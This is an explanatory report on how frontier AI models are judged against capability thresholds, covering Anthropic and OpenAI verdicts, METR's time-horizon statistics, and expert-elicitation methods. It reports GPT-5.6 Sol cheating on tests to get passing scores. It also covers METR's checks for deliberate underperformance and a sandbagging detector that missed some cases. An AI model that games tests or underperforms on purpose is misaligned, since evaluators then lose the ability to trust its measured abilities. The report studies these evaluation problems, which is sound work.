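Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives a different kind of verdict for each of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model has crossed the lower one, but treats it as though it has because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic handled the same way. The model therefore gets the corresponding safeguards, including classifiers that check conversations in real time and protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk in this area "low but still not negligible".

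This approach avoids a judgement that the tests can't support. Anthropic points out that the model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less if the necessary safeguards are already in place. If Opus 5 is below the threshold, the drawback is that its users face some unnecessary restrictions.

Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It argued that Opus 5 is less capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. For the same reason, Anthropic ran only automated tests and left out expert red teaming and trials with human participants.

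But on those automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. It scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is stronger relied on other evidence, including a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a protein-design campaign. The goal was 30 designs that would bind to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

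Two failures are weak evidence of inability. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail both 5% of the time. The failures may also partly reflect poor elicitation, since a skilled team might learn to stop the model from checking its work endlessly. Anthropic replies, in effect, that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most scientific help out of models. That makes misuse harder, but it also makes evaluators more likely to underestimate what models can do.

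A verdict based on comparison with another model can also be wrong because the verdict on that other model was wrong. If Mythos 5 were above the threshold, Opus 5 could be weaker than Mythos 5 and still be above the threshold.

Anthropic had been more explicit about such doubts in February. It judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the higher threshold then in force for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because experts using the model still made critical errors that made their protocols unworkable. But Anthropic said this conclusion was less clear than it would like and carried substantial uncertainty. Restrictions on access to information limited what the company knew about likely attackers and about how a model's capabilities would translate into real danger.

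### What replaced the survey

Anthropic also determined that Opus 5 was below the threshold for AI research. It no longer relies on its older research tasks, because recent models exceed the best human results on almost all of them. It now relies mainly on staff experience. Staff used the model extensively in their daily work before release, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

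The threshold had also changed. The old one described the work of a single entry-level researcher. A model now meets the first criterion only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, so a model that could do every junior researcher's job might still not meet it.

The second criterion, an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, partly addresses METR's objection that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. Anthropic found no sustained doubling. It tracks the pace partly with an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on this index (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), which was above the historical trend and close to Mythos 5's score of 161.3. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive. It also measures internally how much AI speeds up its research, but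 publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

These grounds are broader than 16 survey answers but harder to check. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because it had a question, a list of possible answers and a number of respondents. The Opus 5 card gives none of these for the judgement based on daily use, so outsiders can't tell how many employees agreed or how sure they were.

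### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra was a claim about its evidence. If the company ruled out a capability only when it put the chance that a model had crossed the threshold below 1%, it would say "cannot rule out" at both 2% and 80%. A developer could also use the phrase either because it had seen alarming results or because its tests were too weak to rule anything out.

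Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. This did not make the August statement a successful forecast, because later results cannot prove a "cannot rule out" statement wrong. The statement would have been equally true if further tests had shown that the model was well below the threshold.

Saying that a threshold crossing cannot be ruled out can still be useful as a basis for precaution. It lets a developer act before it has proof, and shifts the burden to whoever wants to show that the model is safe. What the statement commits the developer to depends on the developer's policy. Later confirmation changes little if the developer applies the threshold's safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a crossing, but the statement is only a warning if the developer waits for confirmation before applying them.

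Developers with similar doubts can word their verdicts differently. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" its research threshold while acknowledging uncertainty about whether the model had reached it. "Cannot rule out" would also have fitted much of the evidence. A reader comparing only the headline verdicts on Astra and Opus 4.6 could easily mistake a difference in how much proof each company required for a difference in what it knew.

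### "If trends hold"

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, METR concluded that further development over the next six months would pose a low risk in two areas if trends held. The two areas were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that acquires and keeps the resources to operate independently of people. METR added that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for example through an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

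METR first measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and found that this fitted the existing trend. It then extended the trend using deliberately fast assumptions, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most reasonable versions of the calculation stayed below 20 hours. Finally, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for either danger, partly because AI agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

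The result is a conditional probability, and a decision-maker also needs to know how likely the condition is:

P(danger) = P(danger | trend holds) × P(trend holds) + P(danger | trend breaks) × P(trend breaks)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trend breaks, and the chance of danger is 1% if it holds and 30% if it breaks. The overall chance of danger is 0.9% + 3%, or 3.9%, and most of it comes from a break in the trend, which the verdict does not cover. METR did not estimate the probability of a break, but hoped to work with developers on assessing it in future.

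The condition also needs a clear definition. In its earlier report on GPT-5, METR limited its claim to further improvements no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, so a dangerous leap would have fallen outside the claim by definition. METR recognised this circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months. The new version still excludes exceptional breakthroughs and increases in computing power, so anyone checking the forecast needs to know in advance how large a surprise counts as exceptional.

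METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without independently verifying them. For example, OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If either assurance were false, the verdict could be wrong even if the trend held.

METR thought the model was unlikely to have misled it significantly by deliberately underperforming without leaving traces, but it called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like. A search of the model's written reasoning had found no real cases of deliberate underperformance, but the search software had caught only 79% of the artificial examples in an earlier test.

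A conditional verdict of this kind also requires a stable measurement of the trend, which had become harder to obtain by June 2026. METR (2026) reported that its time horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its methodological choices.

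## Extending a measured trend to a threshold

METR judged the risk from further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low if a trend in time horizons held. An evaluator who knows what time horizon would amount to crossing a threshold can also use the trend to estimate when models will cross it, by extending a line through the horizons of successive models. Modest changes in the inputs can move the estimated date by years.

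### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. When it has no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

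The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of a task in human time. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable, and reduces the weight of each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon for 80% success follows from the same two numbers:

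80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 reproduces its 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. With these values, the curve gives the model a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and a 17% chance on a 167-hour task (a month of full-time work). No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so no result directly supports the 17% figure.

METR calculates its 95% interval with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the study. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

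### From a line to a date

The next step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles in a constant time, D. If the current horizon is H and the threshold is at H*, then

days until crossing = D × log₂(H* / H)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the threshold is a work-month of 167 hours and the best current model has a horizon of 16 hours, the threshold is log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings away.

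Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of that interval.

| Current horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Days at D = 89 | Days at D = 131 | Days at D = 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 382 | 563 | 842 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 301 | 443 | 663 |
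| 55 hours | 1.6 | 143 | 210 | 314 |

The shortest wait, counted from April 2026, ends around September 2026, and the longest ends in the summer of 2028. Each combines an extreme horizon with an extreme doubling time, so both are less likely than the middle values. But even the middle row spans almost a year.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted such lines to METR's data in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. On the trend since 2023, a leading model would reach a work-month around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. On the trend since 2019, the date was November 2028. The first date is about two months later than the table's 443 days would imply, because Malo and colleagues started from the fitted line, which stood at only about 10 hours in April 2026, and not from the best model. They also left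 out models with horizons above 16 hours. The range reflects only the choice of models, and would be wider if it allowed for a different set of tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives 2030 for the same threshold, based on the long-run trend in METR's original 2025 paper.

The choice between these lines depends on what caused the recent acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the fast pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. If so, extending the 89-day trend for several years would be a mistake. The measured doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the time-horizon estimates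 for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Progress may also depart from constant doubling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that constant doubling fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR saw no sign of growth levelling off, but the early part of a levelling-off curve looks like constant doubling, so the data could not show where a ceiling might be.

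Doublings could also get faster. METR thinks there is a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case doublings must speed up at some point. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the wait from 16 hours to a work-month would shrink from 443 to about 390 days. The effect is much larger for distant thresholds. The wait for three years of full-time work, or about 6,000 hours, would fall from 3.1 to 2.1 years. If each doubling took 10% more time instead, that wait would rise to 4.5 years.

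The AI forecasting group AI Futures uses a model with a parameter of this kind to predict when an AI could take over the work of an AI company's whole coding staff. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

### Where the threshold lies

All of these calculations take the threshold's position as given. Developers' policies don't state their thresholds in hours, so someone has to judge which time horizon corresponds to, for example, replacing a research team. If that judgement is uncertain, measuring the model better may hardly reduce the uncertainty about a crossing.

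An example with invented inputs shows how much this can matter. Ability and the threshold are both in doublings above one hour, so 16 hours is 4 and 167 hours is about 7.4. If the evaluators' credences about the model's ability follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, they think the true horizon is probably between 8 and 32 hours. If the threshold is exactly 167 hours, the chance that the model has already crossed it is then about 0.04%.

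Now suppose the evaluators are also unsure of the threshold, with a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 2. They still consider 167 hours the best guess, but think the true value is probably somewhere between 42 and 670 hours. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

P(crossed) = Φ((4 − 7.4) / √(1² + 2²))

The result is about 6.5%, where the function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The chance of a crossing has risen from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 15, although the model and its test results have not changed. If further tests established that the model's horizon was exactly 16 hours, the chance would fall only to about 4.5%. Evaluators in this position would learn more by studying what a model needs in order to be dangerous.

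One of the AI Futures forecasters used to think a model would need a time horizon of three years before it could take over the coding, and now thinks it would need one year. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would bring a constant-doubling forecast forward by 141 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by 311 days if it doubles every 196 days.

It is also unclear what such long horizons mean. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while people usually do month-long projects with others. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback. None of METR's tasks involve interacting repeatedly with a person, so its data give no basis for choosing between these meanings. Two forecasters who both require a three-year horizon may therefore have different abilities in mind.

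### Why tests inform least near their ceiling

Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely a result can pin down an unknown quantity, shows how little a saturated test reveals about a strong model. For one attempt at a task with success probability P, the logistic curve gives

information = β² × P(1 − P)

when ability is the logarithm of the time horizon. The quantity P(1 − P) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 100%.

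| Chance of success | P(1 − P) | Attempts that carry as much information as one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 250 |

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, calculated the information in 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks that 12 models had answered. The share of questions that carried almost no information was 44% for a model of middling ability within the group and 88% for the most able model. The 88% figure was partly a result of treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact. It fell to 6.5% when Mandujano Reyes allowed for errors in the difficulties, but only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models could be ranked with 95% confidence.

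METR's suite has the same problem at its upper end. METR has measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Only five tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before*. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "now nearly saturated". Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

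When few tasks are informative, a handful of them can determine the result. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. The difference came almost entirely from a set of research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which involved training a small language model, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects noise in the estimates. *How to game the METR plot* warned in 2025 that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons then fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

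Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. But a test can still separate two models whose intervals overlap. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both horizons together. METR therefore considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but still advises against reading much into differences of 10% or 20%. The objection is stronger for trends over a few months, which may depend on two or three models.

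### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR got three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts. The model had often cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the intended work. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with them counted as successes and with them left out.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait until a work-month at D = 131 |
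|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 509 days |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 162 days |
| Success | more than 270 hours | – | none: already passed |

None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is clearly right. Marking them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out discards the only results on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

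METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. According to The Decoder, METR concluded that the model was not far above the best existing models. Using indirect evidence is reasonable when the direct measurement fails, but a judgement that relies on the trend is not evidence that the trend has continued.

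### Other curves through the same data

Several statisticians have re-analysed METR's results. None of those described here disputes that horizons have grown very fast, but they disagree about how precisely a model's horizon can be estimated from the data and whether the results support any conclusions about longer tasks.

METR found that the logistic curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When it changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered record was better than the real one. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks, and the data include too few long tasks to correct this. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent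 models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. One alternative, which gives every model the same slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether tasks that take people longer are steadily harder for AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

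Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version of METR's method, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two sets of curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis changes current estimates little. It matters more for extrapolation, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly steady relation between task length and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. A small improvement could carry a model past the work-month if difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 167 hours, but if it rises steeply there, the horizon could stall for a long time while models keep improving.

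Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, included this variation in a Bayesian analysis. Suppose a model succeeds 99%, 80% and 20% of the time on three one-hour tasks. Its chance of success is 80% on the task of middle difficulty, but only 66% on a task drawn at random from the three. An analyst therefore has to decide whether an 80% horizon describes a typical task or a random one. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), this choice changes the 80% horizon in Moss's analysis by a factor of about ten. A statistician who does some work with METR replied to Moss that averaging over the tasks was correct and that he had done the same in his own model. Moss also concluded that the data are not enough to determine which trajectory the horizons are following.

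The choice of curve matters most far beyond the tested range. If every further hour of human work adds the same risk of failure, as in the earlier example of a 48-hour task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 167-hour task about 0.07% of the time. A logistic curve with a β of 0.6 gives about 20%, even though it has the same horizon, which is the figure METR publishes.

Later analyses concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, which would favour the higher estimate. Zhao shows that the success curve alone cannot support this conclusion. Some tasks carry a higher risk than others, and the successes among long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The average curve therefore flattens as though the risk were falling, even if the risk is constant within every task.

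Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Using these, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk. In the newer data, that pattern disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The conclusions also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, including that a long task behaves like a continued version of a shorter one. Zhao suggests checking that assumption directly by testing models on the same task at several lengths.

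### What a published interval includes

METR's interval allows for the selection of tasks and attempts, and takes everything else in the calculation as given.

| Source of uncertainty | In METR's interval? | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Yes | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower 50% horizons for recent models |
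| Errors in the human times | No | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Scoring of cheating | No | From 11 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Line through successive models | No | A work-month in 2027, 2028 or 2030 |
| Difference between test tasks and other work | No | Horizons 40–100 times shorter for visual computer use |

The errors in the human times are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the horizons of the best models will tend to be too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. This is also an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out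 any reduction in the horizons from zero to 60%.

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the measurement. Most of its alternative analyses gave results within the published intervals, which suggests that the other errors are not large. But most of the alternatives lowered the estimated horizons of recent models, so an evaluator can't assume that the errors cancel out.

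The interval also doesn't account for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, whereas much real work is messy and depends on knowledge of a particular project. A two-hour task in the suite is closer to what a newly hired person could do in two hours than to what an experienced member of the team could. METR found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

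METR applied the same method to visual computer use and obtained horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If a threshold depended on that kind of work, it would be a further 5.3 to 6.6 doublings away, or about 1.9 to 2.4 years at 131 days per doubling. This estimate assumes that horizons for visual computer use double at the same rate as those for software.

The forecast also depends on the success rate required. The highest estimate in METR's series is 17.4 hours for 50% success, but only 3.1 hours for 80%. At 80%, Malo and colleagues place the work-month in September 2028 on the trend since 2023 and in August 2030 on the longer trend. METR adds that some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A threshold for misuse by attackers who can try repeatedly may require a much lower success rate.

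A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be fully reliable at one dangerous task while its average horizon is still well below that task's length. An evaluator concerned about a few specific tasks should test those or close substitutes, because the average could overstate or understate the model's ability on them.

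### Measuring ability after saturation

Evaluators could add harder tasks, but tasks that take a person a month would be very expensive. To time a single one, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of those people would fail the task. By the time the tasks were ready, they might be too easy for the latest models. According to Malo and colleagues, METR no longer actively updates its series of horizons, which ends with models released in April 2026.

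Another approach is to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an index, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and can take in new tests as old ones saturate. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units have no meaning outside the index. A forecaster who extends the line still has to judge what score would correspond to a dangerous ability, which may be even harder than judging what number of hours would.

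*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information from tests that models already pass. Two models may solve the same problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns, and the transcripts of their work show the difference. To test the method on past releases, the researchers took the models of one half-year as a reference group, kept only the tasks that its three best models had all solved, and used transcripts of correct solutions to predict how capable the next half-year's models would be on harder tasks.

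The best method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one from the more capable model. Across 16 new models and four fields, its average squared error was less than a fifth of the baseline's. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the reference group, making no allowance for progress. Three other methods, including one that scored each transcript separately, did not reliably beat the baseline.

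Evaluators would also need full transcripts, but developers of closed models do not consistently release their models' written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. A straight line through earlier models can miss the same kind of jump in capability, so agreement between the two methods would be weak evidence that a new model had not made one.

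## Structured questioning of experts

When evaluators need experts to judge what test scores and trends mean for a threshold, they can simply ask for opinions, as Anthropic did in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, or use expert elicitation, which sets out what the experts read beforehand, which questions they answer and how the organisers combine the answers.

### Why informal opinions are unreliable

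People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. If a colleague suggests a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, an evaluator will probably settle on a lower figure than if the colleague had suggested 40%, even if neither suggestion had any basis.

Experts also tend to be overconfident. When they give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, the answer usually falls outside much more than 10% of the time. Their best guesses may be sensible, but a developer who treats the upper end of such a range as the worst case will too often find that the true value is higher.

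In meetings, people may also defer to the most senior or most confident speaker, which makes the group's agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. The correction for clustered test attempts applies here too. If the errors of ten experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as that of 1.8 independent experts.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, is mainly a way to reduce deference among experts. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for high and low values, so nobody knows which estimate came from the most senior person. The experts revise their figures, and the process repeats until they converge or reach a set number of rounds. Experts may still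 move towards the middle of the group just because it is the middle, so convergence alone doesn't show that they have learned anything.

Delphi studies are slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite an estimate that three rounds take three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A landmark study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

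The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a shorter variant. Experts study the question and estimate alone, discuss their answers openly, then make a second estimate in private. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

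IDEA deals with overconfidence through the way experts state each estimate. They answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts who think about both extremes first are less likely to anchor on their best guess. They also choose their own level of confidence, which people seem to find easier than giving an interval for a level somebody else has set.

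The drawback is that one expert's interval may come with 60% confidence and another's with 90%, so the organisers have to rescale them before comparing them. The usual rule stretches each side of the interval in proportion:

new bound = best guess + (old bound − best guess) × (new confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess is a 5% chance that a model could carry out an attack, and the expert is 60% confident that the chance lies between 2% and 15%. To convert this to 80% confidence, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound becomes 5 − 3 × 1.33 = 1%, and the upper bound becomes 5 + 10 × 1.33 = 18.3%.

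Proportional stretching is only a convention. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the factor would be 1.52 and the upper bound about 20%. The rule can also produce impossible values, such as a negative probability, which the organisers then have to raise to zero. More importantly, it assumes that this expert's "60%" intervals contain the truth 60% of the time. If they contain it only 40% of the time, the factor should be 2 and the interval 0% to 25%.

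### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to test whether experts' intervals can be trusted. Along with the real questions, experts answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is well calibrated.

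The calibration score measures how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of calibration questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in range i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

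| Expert's intervals | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 |
| Too narrow | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| Much too narrow | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving intervals too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. If the second expert had twice the information score of the first, the first would still get 82% of the weight in a panel of those two. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, as the third expert's probably would, get no weight.

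Reputation and seniority do not affect these weights. For AI, it is difficult to find calibration questions that resemble the real ones. Organisers could ask what share of an unpublished test a released model passed, or how many ransomware attacks companies reported last year. An expert might do well on both and still misjudge how much a future model would help a criminal group, since nobody has received feedback on such judgements.

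### How to combine the answers

Many panels give every expert the same weight, but the organisers still have to choose a pooling rule. If three experts put the chance of a crossing at 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286:

(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.4286)^(1/3) ≈ 0.061

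Odds of 0.061 correspond to a probability of about 5.8%. A developer that adds safeguards when the chance exceeds 10% would add them under the first rule but not under the other two.

The mean is suitable when one expert is right and nobody knows which. The median protects the result from an expert who has misread the question, but it would also stay at 5% if the third expert had good reasons to say 90%. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to very low probabilities. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the pooled estimate would fall from 5.8% to 1.3%, while the mean would barely change. An answer of exactly zero would reduce the pooled estimate to zero, whatever the others thought.

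The order of the calculation also matters when a risk depends on several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance of success while another gives each 30%. If the organisers calculate each expert's probability for the whole attack and then average the two, they get about 30%. If they average the experts' estimates at each step and then multiply, they get 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The second calculation leaves out that an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others.

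### The pilot study

SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, has used IDEA to connect benchmark results with real attacks. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues described a cybercrime group that sends targeted phishing messages to a company in the S&P 500 stock index, installs malware and then steals data or money. The experts estimated only the group's chance of successfully developing and deploying the malware, assuming that the earlier steps had worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% if the group had no help from a language model.

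Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, as their measure of AI ability. Human teams have competed on these tasks, and the fastest team's time is a rough measure of each task's difficulty. The researchers picked five tasks with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if it could use a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

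Nine experts attended the two-hour online workshop in two groups. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Two left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded another two who had misunderstood the question. That left seven experts for the first two tasks and five for the rest. The table gives the average of each group's final estimates.

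| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Could leading models reliably solve such tasks at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | Yes |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | No |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | No |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | No |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | No |

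The last column relies on tests that the UK and US governments' AI institutes ran in late 2024. Leading models consistently solved most tasks of up to about 32 minutes, but only a few harder ones. Four of the five rows therefore concerned models that did not yet exist. The two groups almost agreed about the ability models already had, but differed by 34 percentage points on the hardest task.

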